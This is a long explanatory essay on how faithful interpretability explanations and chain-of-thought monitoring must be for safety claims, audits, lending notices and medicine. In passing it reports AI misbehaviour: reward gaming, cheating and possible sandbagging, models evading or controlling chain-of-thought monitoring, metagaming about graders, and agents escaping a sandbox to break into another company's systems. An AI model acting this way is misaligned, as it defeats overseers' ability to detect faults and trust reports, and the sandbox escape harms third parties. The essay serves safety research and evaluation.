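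Steering with the NLA's own text is a partly independent test of its explanations. The team gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that promised a reward for even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one, and the model answered with even numbers. They then edited the explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty, ran the original and edited text through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did. The reconstructor built the vector but didn't control the model's answers, so the test could have failed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice. But the added vector may work like a new instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that the original state was a belief about rewards.

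Finally, some problems never appear among the suggestions. When the team looked for test awareness in a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, its NLA measure flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did, because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant passage. Each NLA also reads only one layer, and the hidden motive never appeared in the explanations from the later layer's NLA. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor (a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input appears). Checking all 20 suggestions therefore can't show that a model has no hidden problem, because the problem may not be on the list.

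## What happens when an unfaithful explanation supports a safety claim?

An auditor can prove that a model has a hidden fault by finding it. Anthropic's team did this when it found the half-translated training data behind the Russian replies. After that, it no longer mattered whether the explanations that had led the team to the data were true. But a safety claim is usually that something is absent, such as a hidden goal, and no single discovery can prove that. The auditor can only report having looked and found nothing.

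How useful that is depends on whether the search would have found a fault if there was one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where pre-release evaluations missed failures that the company saw during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access and built new evaluations and safeguards. After releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

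### What a clean report is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten has a hidden fault. An interpretability method catches 70 per cent of faults and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the fault, and the method flags 70 of them and misses 30. It also passes all 900 sound models. So 930 models get a clean report, and 30 of those are faulty:

30 / 930 ≈ 3.2 per cent

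If p is the chance of a fault before the check and d is the share of faults the method catches, the chance of a fault after a clean report is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If 100 of 1,000 cases have a fault, a method that catches 20 per cent of faults and raises no false alarms misses 80 of them and gives 980 clean reports. A clean report therefore lowers the developer's estimate of the chance of a fault only from 10 per cent to 80 / 980, or about 8.2 per cent.

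| Share of faults the method catches (invented) | Faulty models that pass, out of 100 | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10% |
| 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
| 70% | 30 | 3.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.1% |

The method that catches 20 per cent of faults is still useful for finding them, because it never raises a false alarm and all 20 of its flags lead to real faults. But it is nearly useless as the basis of a safety claim, because it misses the other 80 per cent.

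A single score can hide this difference. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, scores a monitor for misbehaviour by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it passes. The method that catches 70 per cent of faults and never raises a false alarm scores 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. A method that caught every fault but also flagged 30 per cent of sound models would score 1 × 0.7, which is the same. A clean report from the second method would rule the fault out, but only 100 of its 370 flags would be right. Anyone claiming that a model is safe therefore needs to know d, the share of faults caught, by itself.

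Nobody knows d for the faults that matter most, because nobody has a collection of real hidden faults to test on. Developers estimate it by planting faults and counting how many the method finds, but planted faults may be easier to find. Suppose a developer plants a fault by training the model on documents, and the explanations respond to the documents' stilted wording rather than to the fault. The method might then catch 70 per cent of planted faults but only 20 per cent of those that arise naturally. The developer would believe that a clean report had lowered the chance of a fault to 3.2 per cent when it was really 8.2 per cent, and could not detect the error from the report.

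Running the method again doesn't help if it misses the same faults each time. Suppose two methods each catch 70 per cent of faulty models, and their misses are unrelated. Together they would miss 9 of the 100 faulty models, and the chance that a model with two clean reports is faulty would be 9 / 909, or about 1 per cent. If both miss the same 30 models, the chance stays at 3.2 per cent.

### When a false explanation is worse than none

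Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that false but convincing explanations create unsupported confidence in AI. The weak method still removes 20 faulty models that would otherwise have got through, but false confidence in it can lead a developer to release models it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the chance of a fault is below 5 per cent. Without any method, it estimates a 10 per cent chance and holds the model back. If it wrongly believes that its method catches 70 per cent of faults, it estimates a 3.2 per cent chance for a model that passes and releases it. About 8 in 100 of the models released this way have the fault.

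Madsen and colleagues mention a division of labour that would avoid this. People would use explanations added after training where they can verify them, as in drug discovery, where a laboratory can test each hypothesis. For critical applications, they would follow Rudin and use models designed to be interpretable. But Madsen and colleagues do not think either approach has had many successes, and they note that supposedly interpretable models often contain parts that nobody can interpret.

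### Explanations chosen to make a model look fair

Suppose a lender's model decides by postcode, and most people in the rejected postcodes belong to one ethnic minority. A regulator asks how the model works. The lender could accurately answer that it decides by postcode, but says that it decides by income. The regulator checks this explanation against 1,000 past decisions, finds that it predicts 950 of them, and ends the inquiry.

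The lender has reported a true figure, but its choice of explanation misleads the regulator. Many simple models will agree with a complicated one on most cases, so anyone who wants to look respectable can search for one that fits well and leaves out the embarrassing variable. Aïvodji and colleagues warned of this practice in 2019 and called it fairwashing. The people it harms most, the high earners refused because of their address, are hard to see in the average.

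A regulator who can query the model has a simple defence. They can change the postcode on a form, leave the income alone, and see whether the decision changes, but only if they think to test postcodes. Madsen and colleagues note that fairness statistics share this limit, because they measure only attributes that someone chose to measure. In their example, a hospital needed people to type patient records into a computer, and accepted only candidates with programming experience. Standard fairness tests don't cover programming experience, but a faithful explanation could have revealed the requirement. If the software's vendor had described it as preferring "candidates with computer skills", the hospital would probably have seen nothing wrong.

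The same thing can happen in AI safety without any intent to deceive. If a team tries ten interpretability methods on a model and its published safety argument describes only the most reassuring result, readers will overestimate d unless they also learn about the other nine.

### Training a model until the tool finds nothing

The quickest way to try to remove a fault may be to train the model until the tool stops flagging it. In the invented example, suppose this training removes the fault from half of the 70 flagged models and leaves it in the other half in a form the tool can't detect. All 1,000 models now pass, but 65 of them, or 6.5 per cent, are faulty. These are the 30 that the tool missed at the start and the 35 in which the fault became undetectable. If the developer had discarded the flagged models instead, 3.2 per cent of the rest would have been faulty. The tool also can't distinguish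 good models from bad ones any more, because every model passes.

The risk is easiest to see with a model's chain of thought, which developers can read and grade directly. If graders penalise suspicious sentences, a model may learn to stop writing them without changing its behaviour. OpenAI found that it had accidentally done some grading of this kind during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have had much effect on how well people could monitor the affected models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment from Redwood Research, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra worry that the news would otherwise have caused.

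### Chain of thought: unfaithful and still informative

There is substantial evidence that chains of thought leave things out. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary of the work, the hints swayed the models, but the models often did not mention them in their reasoning.

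Chen's team planted hints in its prompts, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too. In some cases, a model took an illogical step, then identified that step as illogical when the researchers asked about it in a separate run. Only a fairly small share of responses was unfaithful, but the chance of at least one unfaithful response grows as an agent works through a long task. If one response in 100 were unfaithful, and the failures were independent, a task with 100 responses would have about a 63 per cent chance of including an unfaithful one.

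Many researchers nonetheless treat the chain of thought as evidence of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) surveyed papers that use it and found that about a quarter presented it as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher in two fields where mistakes can cause serious harm, medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

A safety argument that treats the chain of thought as a full and accurate explanation has a false premise. The chain of thought may still be good evidence, because a monitor doesn't need a full explanation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this argument and tested it in an experiment summarised in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The researchers gave models questions that were not feasible to answer without a clue, and asked whether an automated monitor could tell from the written reasoning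 that a model had used one. When the clue was complicated enough that the model needed its chain of thought to use it, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for the monitor to tell.

Such a chain of thought could still be a poor explanation. A model might spend a page working out what a clue means and then write that it solved the problem from first principles. That last sentence would be false, and anyone who asked the model for its reasons would get the wrong answer. A monitor that read the whole page would still detect that the model had used the clue.

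METR's result means d depends on the kind of fault. A hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C" can influence a model without any written work, so d is low for such influence. A long plan to sabotage a project probably needs written work, so d should be much higher. This agrees with Shah and Farquhar's defence of the chain of thought, but METR's version needs a weaker premise, because METR counted how often the monitor caught the behaviour, which doesn't require deciding whether the text was a faithful explanation.

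Others have also tried to separate the two questions. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that people shouldn't dismiss chains of thought altogether just because they don't always reflect what a model did. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, criticise the usual hint test because it is informative mainly when the hint changes the model's answer. They measure both how faithful the reasoning is and how much it spells out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

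When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. The same review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Anyone can look at the cheating cases and check them. But the judgement about underperformance depends on how likely the reasoning was to show it, and an outside evaluator can't work that out from the text alone. For example, only the developer knows whether training had rewarded clean-looking reasoning. METR had OpenAI fill in a checklist of assurances, and the answers made METR more confident that its monitoring results were not misleading.

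### The reasoning becomes harder to monitor

The argument for monitoring holds only if models need to write out their reasoning and don't adjust what they write. Both conditions can change from one model to the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and elsewhere, called monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. OpenAI's work on monitorability lists changes in training, data and scale that might weaken it.

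By September 2026 the weakening had appeared in a released product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The system card calls the change "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from adversarial tests like this, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

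The two findings are hard to interpret together. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI offers this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, and it may well be. But the flags would also halve, with no change in behaviour, if monitors caught 80 of every 100 violations by Sol and only 40 of every 100 by Astra (again, these numbers are invented). Whether any of the real drop has this cause depends on how much the flags relied on what the models wrote rather than what they did, since monitors can see an unauthorised deletion even if the model doesn't mention it in its reasoning.

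The system card has a similar difficulty with what OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it. OpenAI revised that section a few days after release to emphasise that the count includes only metagaming that the model writes down. If the count fell in a later model, readers would not know whether that model thought about its graders less or just mentioned them less.

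OpenAI expects the trend to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two abilities that should make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over what the reasoning contained. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies but conclude that scaling towards more intelligent systems will make models harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

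METR's finding covers only clues that the model needed written reasoning to use. If later models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, the finding could remain true but cover fewer and fewer of the behaviours that people worry about.

Astra also uses looped Transformers, an architecture that passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a word. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until no human could follow the models' reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release,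 reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### A brain scan, or one more signal

If the written reasoning becomes less informative, the obvious next step is to look inside the network. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already argued for this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in 2025. He hopes for an equivalent of an MRI scan for AI that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie, seek power or give in to jailbreaks. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic a goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Like Gao, he doesn't trust behavioural tests to reveal deception, and he compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

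Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to accept this argument but changed his mind. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he thinks the argument doesn't hold interpretability to the same standard, since interpretability tools would make errors even if no model tried to hide anything. He also thinks it is generally implausible that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. He still values interpretability as one more signal, but in 2025 he thought reading the chain of thought was probably an easier way to make progress. He allows that large numbers of AI researchers might one day find something better.

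A method that catches 70 per cent of problems catches "most" of them, the word Amodei uses in his goal, but in the invented example a clean report would still leave a 3.2 per cent chance of a fault. Nanda tentatively suggests that a highly reliable safeguard might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. To bring a 10 per cent chance of a fault down to 0.1 per cent, a method would have to catch slightly more than 99 per cent of faults. Published results are far below that. When auditing agents with natural language autoencoders could not search the Haiku model's training data, they found its planted motive in at most 15 per cent of attempts. If d were 15 per cent, one clean report would lower the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to 8.6 per cent.

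A developer could therefore reach Amodei's goal and still lack the evidence for a strong safety claim, as Nanda would expect. But the scan would be far more useful than today's tools if its mistakes were largely independent of those made by behavioural tests, because the two together would miss much less than either alone. Faithfulness matters here because an explanation that follows the model's internal computation has some chance of catching a fault that the model's outputs conceal. An explanation that mostly summarises the text the model is reading will tend to miss such a fault when the text gives no sign of it.

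### What a safety case asks of monitoring

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to other safety-critical industries. Safety cases usually support a decision to deploy a system, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea earlier, during training. It proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

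The guidelines ask four things that bear on monitoring evidence, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express:

- A live monitor should have high recall, which is another name for a high d. Serious alerts should reach a person on call and pause the run automatically.
- Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to write reasoning that pleases them.
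- Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- Developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can trust the record after an incident.

The rule about graders protects the monitor's d from the training process. The rule about test recognition concerns whether a good test result can be trusted, and doubt about this led Anthropic to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests. A developer could follow all four rules and still not know the monitor's recall on faults that nobody planted, which is the number a safety case needs most.

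OpenAI has since released some evidence about its monitors. In October, Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* described a layered system. Probes look for patterns in a model's activations, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and agents can then read the whole transcript. OpenAI replayed the records of a July incident in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, it had also taken less than 15 minutes to flag a model that reached the live internet during training.

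The September alert is better evidence than the replay, since OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after the July incident and knew what that incident looked like. But both are presence claims. They show that the monitors can catch an escape, which leaves traces in a computer system whatever the model writes. Estimating d also requires the number of incidents the monitors missed, which can't be counted if nobody noticed them.

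OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now uses safety cases and combines several kinds of protection so that it depends less on any one. That is sensible if the protections fail for different reasons. Model reviewers that read the reasoning and agents that read the full transcript would both be weaker if the model stopped writing down its intentions, so they probably miss some of the same problems. Probes on activations might not have this weakness.

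Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will assess four claims listed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post about the agreements. Three are absence claims: training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, strong tests do not bring out subversion, and models have not attempted it during internal use. The fourth is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. This claim is about d, so it determines how much evidence a finding of "no attempts" during internal use provides. Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess.

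## How faithful must an explanation be for a given use?

A safety case needs an explanation that would have revealed a fault if there had been one, but most uses need less. An analyst can forecast next month's loans with an explanation that is wrong for 5 per cent of applicants, and an auditor can use mostly false suggestions if they are quick to check. Many authors conclude that an explanation should be fit for purpose, meaning faithful to the degree and in the respects that its use requires.

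### Faithful enough

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness should be judged by degree. They observed that researchers usually treated it as a yes-or-no property and declared a method unfaithful after finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail such a test, because an explanation is simpler than the reasoning it summarises. If a heat map can take 1,000 forms and a network reasons in 10,000 different ways, at least one map must represent ten or more ways of reasoning. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for measures that would show when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice.

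They suggested two ways to grade how faithful a method is. One is by model and task, since a method might be faithful when a model classifies film reviews but unfaithful when it answers questions. The other is by type of input, so that people could rely on the method for only some inputs, or even for a single decision. A forecaster could then use the income explanation of the postcode lender for most applicants, but not for those whose income does not match their postcode.

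Jacovi and Goldberg left the measures for others to work out. One candidate is the average error L(e) from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, taken over the questions that matter for the intended use. By that measure, the income explanation forecasts the lender's decisions well but fails completely to predict the effect of a pay rise.

### Who is asking, and what they want to know

Philosophers have tried to say how an explanation's purpose determines what it should contain. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) starts from the fact that different people need different things explained. He uses David Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science to separate the questions people can ask about an opaque system and describe the kind of answer each one needs. Nyrup and Robinson's explanatory pragmatism (2022) also makes interpretability relative to a purpose, and Joshi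 and colleagues count it among the forerunners of today's pragmatic interpretability.

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, objects that knowing who is asking is not enough to choose an explanation method. A loan applicant who is interested in machine learning might ask both why the bank refused her and how its system works, and the two questions need different answers. Buchholz therefore wants people to specify what they are explaining, to whom, and why before they choose a method, and to use a method if and only if it serves that end. He points out that the European Union's data protection law and its draft AI Act, as they stood when he wrote, required transparency without saying precisely what it was for, which makes it hard to tell whether a method meets the requirement.

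Buchholz rules out a detailed account of the system's internal processes for a loan applicant with no expertise. A counterfactual statement might suit her better, for instance that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. This statement leaves out nearly everything about the model, which does her no harm, but it still has to be true, and it would be false if the bank's model used only postcodes. An explanation's purpose can justify an omission much more easily than an error. Buchholz's account helps more with choosing the kind of explanation than with deciding how accurate it must be.

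### What evidence a claim needs

Joshi and colleagues connect an explanation's purpose to the accuracy it needs by asking what kind of claim the user is relying on. They use the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. A claim on the lowest rung, association, is that A and B occur together. A claim on the middle rung, intervention, is that changing A changes B. A claim on the top rung, counterfactual, is that changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

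The difference between the top two rungs is easy to miss. Suppose a model refuses 40 out of 100 harmful prompts, and refuses 60 after researchers add the direction r to its activations. This is good evidence that adding r raises the refusal rate on such prompts. Perhaps 20 prompts changed from an answer to a refusal and the rest stayed the same. But the total would also be 60 if adding r had reversed every response, with the model refusing the 60 prompts it used to answer and answering the 40 it used to refuse. A developer therefore can't tell from the average whether adding r would have stopped one particular jailbreak.

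The developer can find out by running that prompt again with r added. This is a great advantage over medicine, where nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. But the result applies only to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires an account of how the model's parts depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims about the insides of models, taken from 50 papers, and found that readers could take roughly half as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, some researchers overwrote an activation, saw the output change, and wrote that the component "encodes" something. The study was a pilot, and the annotators had to judge how strong a claim each verb made, even though researchers may use such verbs by convention. Its results show that the wording is loose, but they don't show that the findings are wrong.

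Uses on the same rung can still differ in what they need. Suppose a layer stores two numbers about a text, its sentiment s and its topic t, and a method finds two directions that measure

u = s + t and v = s − t

Suppose an explanation identifies two directions in a network, u = s + t and v = s − t, where s is sentiment and t is topic. A classifier can still recover sentiment exactly, because s = (u + v) / 2. But if an editor mistakes u for sentiment and raises it by 2, leaving v alone, both s and t go up by 1, so the text changes topic as well. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification can work despite this kind of mixing. Steering may only need the group of directions that carries a concept to be separate from the rest, while editing a piece of knowledge needs each individual element to be separate.

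### Six uses compared

| Use | Questions the explanation must answer correctly | Tolerable error | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Where might it be worth looking? | Most suggestions can be wrong if checks are cheap and reliable | Check each suggestion by other means, and compare the time spent with an unaided search |
| Predicting on familiar inputs | What will the model do with inputs like those already tested? | As much as the decision can bear, if the errors do not fall on the cases that matter most | Forecast new cases, and repeat the test as the inputs change |
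| Editing | What will change if someone alters this part, and what will stay the same? | Small misses, and side effects that the editor can find and accept | Make the edit, try related and unrelated inputs, and try equally strong edits elsewhere |
| Contesting a decision | Which facts about this person led to the result, and which changes would have reversed it? | Very little about this case, though the account can leave out the model's internals | Run the model on the same case with the facts changed, singly and together |
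| Certifying the absence of a fault | Would the fault show up if it were there, even on inputs nobody has tried? | Very few missed faults; false alarms mainly cost time | Plant faults and count the misses, allowing for natural faults being harder to find |
| Learning about the world | Does the world work the way the model does? | None on the point in question | Experiment on the world as well as on the model |

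Different uses tolerate different errors, so they can't be ranked on a single scale from lax to strict. Someone contesting a decision needs a short explanation that is right about one person, and its accuracy on everyone else is irrelevant. Someone forecasting next month's total needs an explanation that is right about most people, but it can be wrong about any one of them. Someone certifying a network can tolerate false alarms that would irritate an editor, because the value of a clean report depends on the share of faults the method catches.

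### A lender's reasons

Shanklin and colleagues show that accuracy takes some care to define even when an explanation is used to contest a decision, which seems the simplest of these uses. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons. Official guidance requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

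A team at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It compares the applicant with the profile of someone the bank would approve and divides the difference between their risk scores among the applicant's factors. Each factor's share is its average effect on the score over every order in which the factors could switch from the approved profile's values to the applicant's. The bank then names the factors with the largest shares.

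Suppose an applicant has a short credit history and is using most of her available credit. Together these add 4 points to her risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The procedure splits the 4 points equally:

| Factor | Share of the score | Drop in the score if only this factor is corrected |
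|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent inquiries. If the entry for high credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would lower her risk score more than correcting either listed factor.

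Ranking the factors by the last column would not always work either. If a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting either one alone changes nothing, so the ranking would leave out both. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because it means that an explanation must be accurate about the model but does not specify which claim the explanation should make. The explanation's purpose has to determine the claim, and here it does so only partly. The educational aim of the notices favours comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo procedure permits this comparison, though its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant. How to divide joint effects between factors remains open.

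### Doctors, developers and regulators

Medicine has the same variety of needs. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, distinguishes three kinds of explanation. Engineers use the first to understand how a model works so that they can debug it. The second is causal and describes why an input led to an output. The third gives people what they need to trust a model enough to use it.

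He argues that doctors can often do without any of these. They already prescribe many drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs help. He gives the example of a model that predicts deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. Doctors who see this might reject the model, although its predictions are accurate. If it is used to tell staff when to call the family, they need to know only that it was right in nine of its last ten predictions of death within 24 hours. But he thinks the law should require a causal explanation when a system automatically refuses people loans, jobs or bail.

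Shah's causal category covers both what causes a model's output and what causes the illness, and the two can differ. They agree in a common calculator of heart disease risk, because high cholesterol raises both the score and the actual risk. But in a model that predicts death, a priest's visit raises the prediction without making death more likely.

Researchers at the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator of medical devices, have proposed a way to report how good an explanation is. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, assess four properties separately and in a fixed order:

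1. Consistency, or whether similar inputs get similar explanations.
2. Plausibility, which here means agreement with what experts have marked as relevant.
3. Fidelity, their word for faithfulness.
4. Usefulness, or whether clinicians do the task better or faster with the explanation.

The first three need only existing data, while usefulness needs a study with medical professionals. Checking the first three before usefulness keeps poor explanations from taking up clinicians' time. A card accompanies the results and records the intended users, the task and the known failures.

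The researchers tried the first three steps on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. They compared two kinds of heat map: Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the model to see what each contributes, and Eigen CAM, which summarises the main patterns in the model's activations. Both maps changed noticeably when the researchers altered the radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the model's accuracy held steady. Ablation CAM matched the lesion's true position better and did better on fidelity, which the researchers tested by randomising the model's weights and by masking the highlighted region. They did not measure usefulness or set pass marks, which they say developers must justify for each application.

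The order suits the clinicians for whom Lago and colleagues designed it, but it would be a mistake when searching for faults in a network. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes networks that learned to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted the lungs but also the markers that label the left or right side of the image. The networks did rely on these markers. When researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the networks' output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers revealed the diagnosis, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

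No radiologist would mark those labels as relevant, so a map that highlighted them would score badly on plausibility. Under the regulator's order of testing, the map might never reach the fidelity test, even though it was faithful and revealed a serious fault. A developer should test fidelity first and investigate any implausible result.

### When faithfulness is not enough

Oh and Jin generalize from the X-ray case to scientists who train a model on some phenomenon, explain the model, and take the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. They usually check that the model predicts well and that the explanation is faithful to the model. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect results on both checks would not justify that inference, because neither check tests how the phenomenon itself works.

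Testing at new hospitals exposed the markers, but it would not expose a shortcut that works at every hospital. Suppose staff always position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that reads the position would then make the same predictions as one that reads the disease, and no amount of ordinary test data would distinguish them. Researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and both require knowledge about patients that they cannot get from the model.

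The problem remains even without a shortcut. Some children might do clock arithmetic by adding the numbers and subtracting any full turn. A network trained on their answers might match them on every sum while using the Fourier method. A faithful explanation of the network would describe that method, and anyone who concluded that the children added this way would be wrong.

Oh and Jin accept that such explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, provided that theory, independent evidence or an experiment on the phenomenon supports them. They argue that if scientists built known causes into the model so that its structure had to match the world's, the match would come from the scientists' assumption and not from the explanation. Their argument does not apply to prediction, because a doctor who only wants to know which patients are ill can rely on a model that has been accurate on similar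 patients.

### Purposes that change

A standard of faithfulness set for one purpose no longer applies when the purpose changes. A hospital might adopt the mortality model to decide when to call families, and a year later an administrator might read its list of important factors for ways to prevent deaths. Limiting priests' visits would lower the number of deaths the model predicts without preventing any. On Buchholz's account, preventing deaths is a new end and needs a new assessment. The card that Lago and colleagues propose would show the administrator that the use had changed, but only if the administrator read it.

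Joshi and colleagues have a stronger reply, which is to find out in advance why an explanation works. They accept that a method that merely works may be good enough for exploration, but argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other accounts of the model that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Developers who know which assumption their result depends on can check it before a new use. This takes more work than the first use requires, so it makes most sense for tools that developers release to people whose purposes they can't foresee.

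### Users who assume too much

People may also read more into an explanation than its makers intended. Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even experts trust explanations too readily. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that approximate explanations are still valuable if people know where and how they depart from the model, as scientists do with idealised theories. This condition is hard to meet because even the makers of an explanation often don't know where and how it departs from the model.

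More faithful explanations would not stop people from relying too much on models. In an experiment that Stanford HAI describes, Microsoft researchers asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's calculations and others saw only its prediction. When an apartment was unusual, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, those who saw the calculations were more likely to accept the model's mistake. The explanation was the model's actual calculation, so it could hardly have been more faithful. The over-reliance came from how people reacted to it, which only a test with users can reveal. This is a reason to measure usefulness separately, as Lago and colleagues recommend, whatever standard of faithfulness one adopts.

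### Who sets the standard

The most serious objection is that whoever chooses the purpose can choose an undemanding one. A lender could say its income explanation is only for forecasting approvals, and the explanation would then meet the lender's standard while giving every rejected applicant bad advice. Buchholz's account partly answers this because it treats the recipient as part of the purpose. A rejected applicant wants to find errors and learn what would change the result, and the income explanation helps with neither.

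Legislators can also set the purpose. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the American notices are meant to discourage discrimination by forcing lenders to give reasons, and to help applicants improve or correct their records. A lender can't avoid the requirement by declaring a narrower aim. But the law leaves many details open, and in the Wells Fargo case a lender's researchers proposed how to settle them. Shanklin and colleagues want anyone who tests an explanation to publish their choices in designing the test and the reasons for them, so that others can object.

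Publishing the choices would let a critic see that the procedure splits joint effects equally. To find out which applicants this harms, the critic would also need to run the lender's model on altered applications. A regulator might be able to do that, but a rejected applicant usually can't.

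## Do the most faithful methods turn out to be the most useful in benchmarks?

Setting a separate standard of faithfulness for each use would matter much less if the most faithful methods also worked best at everything. People could then choose a method by its faithfulness score and skip the slower tests with real users and tasks. Benchmarks make it possible to check this, because they score many methods on the same models and data. One can rank the methods by each score and compare the rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which considers every possible pair of methods:

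(pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

Few benchmarks measure both faithfulness and usefulness. Most measure usefulness alongside a proxy for faithfulness, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations or how well a feature's label predicts when the feature is active.

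### Heat maps and the people who read them

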